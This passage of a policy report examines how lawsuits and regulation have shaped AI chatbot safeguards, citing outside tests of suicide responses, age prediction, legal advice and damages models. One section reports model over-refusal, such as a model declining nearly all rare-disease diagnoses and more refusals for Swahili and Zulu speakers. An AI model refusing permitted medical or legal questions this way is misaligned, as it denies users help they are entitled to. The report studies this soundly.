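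Three newer proposals concern the most advanced models. According to Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none was law on 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
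- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits the chatbot cases. The phone company's customer and the Raine family's son were users, not third parties, and it is unclear whether a false statement about a repair shop would count as an action. A developer would probably respond by spending more on containing its agents than on checking its chatbot's answers.

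President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to challenge and override state AI regulation. The order threatens SB 243 more than it threatens the attorneys general's lawsuits, most of which rely on general state consumer protection laws that do not mention AI. Those consumer protection laws will remain the main source of public enforcement for some time. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act this month, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028, 18 months from now.

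## What firms changed after being sued, and how well it worked

Few lawsuits over chatbots have ended in a judgment, but several firms changed their products soon after someone sued or threatened to. The table lists the best-documented changes in the order the disputes began. Lawsuits were rarely the only pressure on a firm, so the table also shows what else was happening.

| Complaint, suit or ruling | Harm alleged | Change that followed | Other pressures | Outside test |
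|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood threatens to sue OpenAI, spring 2023 | False claim that he went to prison | ChatGPT stops before writing his name, by mid-2023 | Italy's privacy regulator suspends ChatGPT | Informal checks by reporters |
| *Moffatt* ruling, February 2024 | Overpaid air fare | Chatbot disappears from Air Canada's website | Worldwide press coverage | None |
| *Garcia* filed, October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Character.AI adds helpline pop-ups and a model for teenagers, late 2024 | Press coverage, a further lawsuit in Texas | 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours |
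| *Garcia* ruling, May 2025 | As above | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | FTC inquiry, Senate hearing, SB 243 | None found |
| Warning letter to Aesthetify, 2025 | False claim about doctors' qualifications | Filter on the German word for a specialist doctor | None reported | None |
| *Raine* filed, August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Parental controls, September 2025 | FTC inquiry, Senate hearing | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts |
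| | | Update for users in distress, October 2025 | SB 243, OpenAI's restructuring | Better on explicit suicide risk, weak on other conditions |
| | | Age prediction, January 2026 | Plans for adult content | No switch to teen mode in about 1,000 prompts |
| | | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida's lawsuit, multistate investigation | Mixed, with fewer mentions of hotlines |
| Starbuck sues Google and a senator complains, October 2025 | False accusations of sexual crimes | Google removes Gemma from a public website, November 2025 | Senate hearing | None |

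### How ChatGPT responds to distress

In September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued, OpenAI began testing a system that could send individual messages in sensitive conversations to a more careful model. The head of ChatGPT described it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. On 3 October the company also updated ChatGPT's default model, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

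OpenAI reported large improvements. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two results for hard conversations about suicide and self-harm:

- An automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations, up from 77% for the previous version. The failure rate therefore fell from 23% to 9%.
- In a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers than from the older GPT-4o.

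The automated comparison better shows what OpenAI did after the lawsuit, because part of the 52% improvement came earlier, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model almost three weeks before the Raines sued. Neither result gives the failure rate for ordinary users, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

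In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant was 39%. The announcement does not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many failures as the second.

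Outside tests support some of this progress. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that shortly before the Raines sued, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and got harmful content 44% of the time. Common Sense Media (2025), an advocacy organisation, found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit statements about suicide but still often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers.

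*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest outside test, conducted in March 2026. The researchers asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each through both the ordinary website and the API. Developers pay to use a model through the API, which lacks the website's extra safeguards. The table counts direct answers to the six questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous.

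| Model | Website, out of 600 | API, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 35 | 1 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 0 | 289 |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 86 | 95 |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 16 | 258 |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 1 | 100 |

Claude's website blocked every dangerous answer that the model gave through the API. OpenAI's model declined almost all of these questions on its own, and the ChatGPT website did slightly worse. On the five questions in the next category of risk, however, the ChatGPT website cut direct answers from 61% to 41%.

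A direct answer is not always harmful, and about two-thirds of the direct answers in the two riskiest categories also referred the user to help. Cantor and colleagues tested single messages rather than the months of conversation at issue in *Raine*. They also tested only once, so their results cannot show what changed after the lawsuit. The results do show that a developer can protect its own users while leaving deployers with much weaker safeguards. A small company that uses Claude or Grok for a wellness app would have to build its own safeguards.

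### Alerts to parents and ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens adds filters, instructions and settings to the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI wanted the teen version to be safe even for teenagers whose parents do not use the parental controls, according to Fortune (2026).

Researchers at Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts shortly before the launch in August 2026 and repeated the tests afterwards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to help. The institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates.

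| Share of responses to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or other medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts and is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since the rate for depression dropped from 63% to 3%. Nearly every response before the launch contained a follow-up question, such as whether the user felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause these declines.

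Other results were better. ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. Referrals to hotlines on drug use rose from 4% to 58%.

Testers found that alerts to parents were missing on more than a dozen new accounts, but this finding is harder to assess. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported OpenAI's objection that the link to a parent's account takes several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough. The testers replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert.

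In separate tests that lasted weeks, one account for a 13-year-old triggered two alerts before the launch, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after it. Another triggered two after the launch, each within an hour. Alerts can therefore work, and may have become faster, but two accounts are far too few to estimate how often they fail.

OpenAI could publish that figure. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky (2026) asked how often the system misses a case, how quickly alerts arrive, and how many families have linked their accounts. The last number matters because alerts can help only families that have linked their accounts.

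Some features had little effect or rarely appeared. With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of 80 test runs but completed the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of runs. The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and none during three-hour sessions spread over several chats. If California objected under SB 243, OpenAI could argue that separate chats are not one continuing conversation.

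### Guessing a user's age

All of these protections depend on identifying which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates this from a user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT is supposed to apply the teenage settings.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age prediction with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on school lockers, puberty and homework, and in some they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. A user who says she is 13 is about as easy a case as the system will get, though a longer history might have given the age model more evidence.

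The system also mistakes some adults for teens. Adults complained of being stuck in teen mode, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026), and some had to submit an official ID or a video of their face to get out. OpenAI has not published how often the system makes this mistake or the reverse, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is too cautious, too lax or inaccurate in both directions.

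### Character.AI's ban on minors

After the *Garcia* lawsuit, Character.AI first tried to make its app safer for teenagers by adding pop-ups with a suicide helpline and a more restricted model for minors. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* concluded that the app and similar products still posed unacceptable risks to under-18s. That September, the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative reported 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours of conversation on accounts registered to children. The testers were trying to find such exchanges, so an ordinary child might encounter fewer.

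On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. This removes the risk for every child the company identifies as a minor, but nobody outside the company appears to have measured how many others still get in. The ban cost Character.AI relatively little, since fewer than one in ten of its users had said they were minors. A similar ban would cost OpenAI more, because 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT in a survey that the Youth AI Safety Institute cites.

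### Blocked names, Gemma and Air Canada

Firms' responses to false statements have been much narrower. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for it. He threatened to sue in spring 2023. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write his name, according to the news site Ars Technica.

In late 2024 users discovered the same block on other names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Another was Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who had made no publicly known complaint. A third was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

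The block kept ChatGPT from defaming a person by stopping it from writing their name, but this also prevented true statements about that person and everyone who shared the name. A researcher showed that a blocked name hidden in an image could stop a conversation. The block apparently did not apply to the API, so a deployer's chatbot could have repeated the original falsehood. OpenAI may have had no better option at the time. When the privacy group noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied, according to noyb, that it could block information about the person but not correct it.

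Google also restricted access to Gemma, a model that developers can download. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her, and she mentioned Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, which he had filed days earlier. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could chat with it, and said that it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use it. Fewer members of the public would see its false answers, but the model was just as likely to produce them.

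The tribunal in *Moffatt* only ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, but the airline appeared to go further. Reporters who visited its website after the ruling found no chatbot, and the airline did not explain why.

### An audit of legal advice

In at least one field, chatbots have become less cautious even as lawsuits have multiplied. Most US states let anyone provide general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested whether chatbots respect that line. The audit, from November 2026, worked as follows:

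1. The researchers collected 65 court cases about people who had practised law without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.
2. They rewrote each client's situation in the first person and added three requests, such as which documents to file and help with writing them.
3. They put the requests to 23 models that developers released between 2023 and 2026, three times each, with and without the user's location. This produced 26,910 responses.
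4. Another language model judged each response against the court's reasoning in that case.

Overall, 58.4% of the responses contained the kind of legal advice that courts reserve for lawyers, whether or not they included a disclaimer. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI's models averaged 76.1%.

Newer models gave legal advice significantly more often. They also seemed to recommend a lawyer less often, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The evidence is stronger for a decline within conversations, where 22 of the 23 models referred users to lawyers or other outside help less often after the first request, typically by about 13 percentage points.

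New instructions to models may be one reason for the change. In January 2026 Anthropic dropped an instruction that had steered its models away from specific legal advice. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave such advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. But Haiku was the default free model and Fable the most capable paid one, so the new instructions may account for only part of the difference.

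The longer trend has a similar weakness. Developers withdraw old commercial models, so Escher and colleagues used downloadable models for most of the history and commercial ones mainly for the present. They therefore compared different products over time, not one product before and after a lawsuit. They also tested through APIs, which leave out the safeguards on the companies' own websites. The automated judge agreed only moderately with human experts, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while two humans reached 0.78.

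Many people who ask a chatbot for legal advice cannot afford a lawyer, so more such advice does not necessarily mean more harm. But four lawyers each reviewed ten conversations and found serious problems. Chatbots failed to ask about essential facts, and some asked immigrants for sensitive details that no professional privilege would protect. In a personal injury dispute, one model suggested making a threat that a lawyer thought could count as extortion.

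Liability has so far put little pressure on firms to invest in safeguards. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over court filings that ChatGPT had allegedly drafted for a claimant, and OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a tool and so cannot practise law. Firms can also escape liability by getting the law changed. After a federal court ruled in 1999 that the program Quicken Family Lawyer practised law, Texas exempted software that carries a disclaimer.

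### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The evidence that complaints led firms to make changes is strongest for the narrow changes, because it is hard to think of another reason to make exactly those. OpenAI blocked Hood's name after he complained about statements about him, and Aesthetify's filter suppressed the word that had prompted the warning letter.

The broader safeguards have too many possible causes to attribute them to the lawsuit with confidence. Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI announced break reminders and said it was working on better ways to detect distress. Within two months of the lawsuit, the FTC began its inquiry into chatbots and children, Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia testified in the Senate, and California passed SB 243. OpenAI was also negotiating its corporate restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had raised concerns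 about children's safety.

The seven lawsuits of November 2025 came too late to cause OpenAI's October update, although the company may have expected them. Character.AI attributed its ban to news reports and questions from regulators, but this is weak evidence that lawsuits didn't matter, because a company being sued has a reason not to mention them.

Firms can also have commercial reasons to add a safeguard. OpenAI had announced that adults would get access to previously restricted content, so it needed to identify minors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. The company might therefore have built an age model even if nobody had sued.

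Firms also change their chatbots without being sued over the problem they are fixing. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

The effects of lawsuits are also hard to separate from those of publicity, because lawsuits create publicity. The Raines' complaint put their son's conversations on front pages and led to his father's testimony. A lawsuit can therefore change a firm's behaviour even if the firm expects to win. This effect does come from letting people sue, but it differs from the one in Shavell's model, in which the firm responds to the damages it expects to pay. If firms respond mainly to publicity, liability will have much less influence on a phone company whose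 errors no newspaper would report.

### What firms disclose about spending

No major chatbot company appears to publish how much it spends on runtime safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed that more than 170 clinicians helped with its work on distress, but not what that work cost. Financial statements normally combine spending on safeguards with research spending or the general cost of running the service.

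The best-known spending promise was OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling future, much more capable AI. Whether or not OpenAI kept that pledge, it did not cover crisis filters.

Company documents provide little other evidence. Aaronson and Moreno counted 391 uses of words such as "safety", "fair" and "privacy" in about 98,000 words of technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but this count doesn't measure how much the companies budget for safeguards.

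Spending would be an imperfect measure anyway, because a safeguard can improve while its budget falls, as with Anthropic's newer filters against weapons requests. More useful measures would be the number of human reviewers, the share of computing power that goes to filters, and each safeguard's error rates. The EU already requires a count similar to the first from very large online platforms, which must report how many people moderate their content.

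### How to measure the effect of liability

Researchers could compare two countries that use the same chatbot when only one changes its liability law. If Germany's version of the EU's new product liability rules takes effect on time, chatbots launched there after 9 December 2026 will face stricter rules on injuries, while Switzerland, which is outside the EU, will keep its own law. Researchers could send the same German-language prompts from accounts in both countries before and after the change.

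Suppose they measure how often a chatbot mishandles messages from users in crisis, and get these invented results:

| Failure rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20% | 12% | –8 points |
| Switzerland | 20% | 15% | –5 points |
| Difference | | | –3 points |

Germany improved by eight points after the new rules, but Switzerland improved by five without them, perhaps because of better models or bad press. That leaves three points to attribute to the rules. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, so the researchers would need several measurements from before the change to check whether the trends had matched until then.

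Germany might also adopt other rules at the same time. The researchers could test for this by tracking wrong answers about exit fees, since the directive does not cover purely financial losses. If those errors also fell by three points more in Germany than in Switzerland, the directive would probably not be the explanation.

The test would need nearly 5,000 independent responses for each country and period to detect a three-point difference reliably. The prompts would have to vary, because sending one prompt thousands of times would mostly show how the chatbot handles that prompt. Running every prompt through both the website and the API, as Cantor and colleagues did, would help separate the effects of runtime safeguards from those of improvements in the model.

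A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, because a firm that fears German courts may install the same safeguard everywhere. But firms can vary safeguards by region, as OpenAI did when it introduced age prediction later in the EU than elsewhere to account for regional requirements. Firms have also known about the directive since 2024 and may have prepared early, which would make its effect look smaller. A court ruling the industry didn't expect, such as one on whether ChatGPT is a product in the coordinated California cases, would avoid this problem.

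Either study needs measurements from before the change, and researchers cannot recover them later because companies update their websites without notice and retire old models within months. Researchers who have not started measuring for the EU directive have only a few days left. The California cases may eventually provide more direct evidence, if the families obtain emails and budgets that show when and why OpenAI approved each safeguard.

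## Why liability can reward measures that defend better than they protect

A safeguard helps a company in court only if the company can prove that it exists and that it matters. Some of the most useful safeguards are hard to prove, which can distort what companies buy:

1. After an injury, a court decides whether the company took reasonable care, often years later, from documents and testimony.
2. Some precautions leave simple evidence. A screenshot proves a warning, and a dated file proves a written policy.
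3. Other precautions show up only in statistics. If retraining cuts the share of long conversations that go wrong from 4% to 2%, the injured user's conversation is still one that went wrong.
4. A precaution that the court overlooks saves the company money only by preventing injuries. A visible one also improves its chances in the cases that remain.
5. A company that compares savings therefore tends to buy too much of what it can document and too little of what it can't.

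Suppose users of a companion chatbot suffer ten serious injuries a year. Every victim sues, and each wins $1 million if the court finds the company careless. The company can buy cheap paperwork (warnings, written policies and records of both), which impresses juries but prevents no injuries. It can also spend $1 million retraining the model for long conversations. This would prevent three of the injuries, but courts wouldn't notice it.

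| What the company buys | Injuries | Chance of losing each case | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 40% | $4 million |
| Retraining only | 7 | 40% | $2.8 million |
| Paperwork only | 10 | 25% | $2.5 million |
| Both | 7 | 25% | $1.75 million |

On its own, retraining saves the company $1.2 million, more than it costs. The paperwork makes each remaining injury cheaper for the company, so once the company has it, retraining saves only $750,000. That is less than retraining costs, so the company skips it and three more people get hurt.

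The result changes if the company can prove what retraining achieved. If that evidence cut its chance of losing to 15%, its expected liability with both measures would be $1.05 million. Retraining would then save $1.45 million beyond what the paperwork saves, and the company would buy it.

### Four measures in court

| Measure | What the company can easily show | What a court may miss |
|---|---|---|
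| Disclaimer | The wording and where it appeared | Whether anyone double-checked an answer because of it |
| Crisis message | That the chatbot gave a helpline number | What the chatbot wrote after the user declined to call |
| Check of answers against documents | That the check ran on every answer | How many false answers it let through |
| Continuous outcome testing | Failure rates over time | How closely the tests resemble real conversations |

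A disclaimer is the easiest measure to prove, since a screenshot shows that it was displayed. The phone company could test whether it works by showing it to half its customers and counting how many in each half look up the cancellation terms. But the company has little legal reason to run that experiment, because claimants could quote a bad result, and a good one would add only a little to a defence that already includes the screenshot.

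AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that *Walters v. OpenAI* gives companies a reason both to reduce false output and to warn users. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) suggests that doing both may defeat a defamation claim. But the court credited OpenAI's efforts, and a company can make great efforts that have little effect.

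The crisis message shows how much the visible part of a safeguard can differ from the rest. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. After that, they varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

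A single referral may satisfy California's SB 243. The results are what one would expect if companies perfected the part that laws and safety tests check, but they don't prove that companies did so. There is no matching test from before the law, and the researchers tested through the API rather than the companies' own apps.

Counting referrals would also be a poor way to find the safest chatbot. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in just 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

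Checking answers against documents prevents more harm than a disclaimer does, but a log of the check is weak evidence of how well it worked. The methods in *Tool Receipts* caught between 52% and 91% of false statements, and a company could truthfully say "we check every answer" whichever method it used. A company could also test whether its chatbot declines to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) does this by giving models search results flawed in various ways and telling them to return only a refusal code if they can't answer reliably.

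Continuous outcome testing means running realistic conversations against every new version of the chatbot and counting the failures. It is the only one of the four measures that shows the company whether the others work, but like monitoring, it can create evidence against the company. If testing helps a company cut its failure rate from 8% to 3%, a claimant can still argue that the company knowingly released a chatbot that failed three users in a hundred.

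### When a policy impresses a judge

The best evidence that courts reward visible measures comes from American employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers adopted anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, partly because the law did not spell out how to comply. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue that first employers and then courts came to see these structures as symbols of compliance. They call this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law regulates end up shaping what judges think the law requires.

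Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested how this affects who wins in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of policy and procedure. A judge "deferred" to a policy by counting it as evidence against discrimination without really scrutinizing whether it worked.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, for example, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy directed her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do."

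Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. Applied to an employee who starts with that chance, the study's estimates imply the following:

| How the judge treats one policy | Employee's chance of winning something |
|---|---|
| Does not rely on it | 43% |
| Defers to it without scrutiny | 20% |
| Examines it and finds it adequate | 19% |
| Examines it and finds it inadequate | 98% |

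An unexamined policy thus helped employers almost as much as one that had passed inspection. Yet many such policies did little for employees. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that goals with real accountability increased the number of women and minority managers, while the far more common diversity training had little effect.

A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy only to justify the decision. The pattern held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, and in rulings on summary judgment, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. But the researchers say they cannot establish whether judges considered the policy before or after reaching a decision.

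Chatbot cases differ from discrimination cases in ways that should help claimants. Discrimination cases often depend on a manager's motive, which nobody can observe, whereas a family can show the jury what a chatbot wrote, and an expert can test the model again if it is still available. About half of the opinions concerned employers' requests for summary judgment, so they are better evidence of how judges decide than of how juries do. But judges know much more about workplaces than about language models, so they may rely even more on familiar signs of care in chatbot cases.

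### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied elderly Medicare patients who had serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. It compared states that had limited doctors' liability, for instance by capping damages, with states that had not. Direct limits reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. According to Kessler's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, the extra treatment that liability had encouraged cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

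That article offers two reasons why liability might work badly in medicine. First, compensation was poorly matched to negligence. Only one in 15 patients injured by negligence received any, and five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Second, health insurers paid for the extra tests, so doctors worried about liability could order them at almost no cost to themselves.

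Later research casts doubt on the size of the effect. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports that the fall in spending shrinks to nearly zero when researchers control for more differences between states. In nine states that capped damages in the 2000s, Medicare spending on doctors' services even rose by 4% to 5%. One possible reason is that some doctors avoid risky patients and procedures for fear of lawsuits, and take on more of them once the threat recedes.

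Chatbot companies pay for their own extra checks, so they have much less reason than doctors to run expensive ones that achieve nothing. Their version of defensive medicine is more likely to be inexpensive measures such as warnings and refusals, which are closer to a doctor turning away a risky patient than to one ordering another scan.

### Does liability make products safer?

Research on manufacturers is more encouraging. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s. Average liability costs raised the intensity of firms' research and development by 15%, but very high costs reduced it. The study compares different firms in one period, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a study that follows firms through a change in the law.

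More innovation does not necessarily mean more safety. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo report that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced patents on medical instruments by about 14% between 1985 and 2005. They think this happened largely because doctors had less to fear from lawsuits and so bought less technology to guard against them. Some of the lost inventions may therefore have protected doctors better than patients.

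Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, come closer to measuring harm. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits, which typically took about seven years, it introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected category, but introductions later recovered. Products launched after the litigation had fewer and less severe reported injuries and malfunctions than those launched before it. This finding is the hardest to explain if lawsuits produce only paperwork.

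But the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and publishes most of them. In the study, this publicity significantly affected how likely firms were to be sued. Chatbots have no comparable national database, so neither claimants nor competitors can see whether one causes more harm than another. Seven years is also a long time for a chatbot, whose developer may replace the model several times before the first trial.

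Liability can also drive suppliers away. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Fearing liability, other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patents on implants other than those in the lawsuits fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing the implants, and patenting recovered four or five years later.

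The researchers say this could happen again in AI, because large suppliers serve many small firms that may go bankrupt. A developer could, for instance, forbid health start-ups from using its model. But unlike DuPont, which did not decide how a jaw implant worked, a developer strongly affects how a chatbot responds to someone in distress through the way it trains the model. An exemption as broad as the one for implant materials would therefore do more to remove useful incentives.

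### When caution goes too far

Refusing a question costs a company little, is easy to document and rarely leads to a lawsuit. Companies generally have no duty to answer, so someone who gets no answer usually has no legal claim, while someone who gets a harmful answer may have one.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 questions about medicines. Good answers are worth $200,000 to users, bad ones cause $50,000 of harm, and the company earns $20,000 from answering. Society gains from the answers, but if the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $30,000 by answering, so it would refuse. If it expected to pay for only a third of the harm, it would answer. When users don't claim for some of their losses, the company has less incentive to buy safeguards, but this can also keep it from refusing questions that are worth answering.

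Recent measurements vary widely between models and tests. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models medical questions in nine languages. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on eight sets of questions.

| Test | Model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
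| Mental health conversations | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 0.5% |
| | The other 18 models | 0% |
| Medical questions in English | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Medical questions in Swahili | GPT-4o | 1.5% |
| Medical questions in Zulu | GPT-4o | 2.0% |
| Medical licensing exam questions | Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| | GPT-5 | 0% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases | Claude Fable 5 | 99.4% |
| | GPT-5 | 0% |

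Fable 5's refusals had little to do with difficulty. It missed questions on the licensing exam mostly by refusing them, and all three other models correctly answered 83% of the questions it missed. When the rare-disease prompt was reworded to remove the mention of a specialist physician, Fable 5 still refused 91% of the cases it had refused before. Most of the refused exam questions concerned basic science, which suggests a filter against the misuse of biology more than a fear of malpractice suits, though Okonkwo and colleagues do not establish the cause. Their tests also date from around the model's summer launch, and developers often adjust such filters.

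A low average over-refusal rate can hide how much refusals harm particular groups. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but in *HealthBench-Psych* Opus 5 refused more often than any other model tested. Its refusals were concentrated on questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. In the rare-disease test, Fable 5 refused nearly every case from a collection made up mostly of severe inherited disorders in children, whose parents may struggle to find a specialist. Most of GPT-4o's refusals were to speakers of Swahili and Zulu.

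Chatbots that refuse legal questions would probably hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer, such as a tenant who has a week to respond to an eviction notice. Liability does not seem to have made such refusals widespread, since Escher and colleagues found that newer models give more legal advice than older ones.

Refusals in a crisis can hurt people the safeguard is meant to help. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07. Together, the groups rated the short-term effects (3.49) worse than the long-term ones (4.07). The sample is small, and the refusals participants judged came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. *Even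 GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abruptly ending a supportive conversation with a scripted hotline message can leave a distressed user isolated.

Some models instead answer dangerous questions they should refuse. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers to questions with deliberately altered medical evidence, including potentially hazardous ones. A court that looked only at refusal rates would learn little about safety, because the same company can refuse a harmless question and answer a dangerous one.

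### How lawsuits can expose hollow measures

Paperwork helps a firm in court only until someone shows that the safeguards it describes don't work. Discovery can turn up an internal test that a policy failed, and an expert can explain that test to a jury. Quinn Emanuel expects evidence about how companies design, train and deploy their systems to become decisive as the current cases proceed. An expert can also create new evidence. A family could use the script from Nepal and colleagues to show what happens after a chatbot gives the helpline number, which would take far less work than developing a new script.

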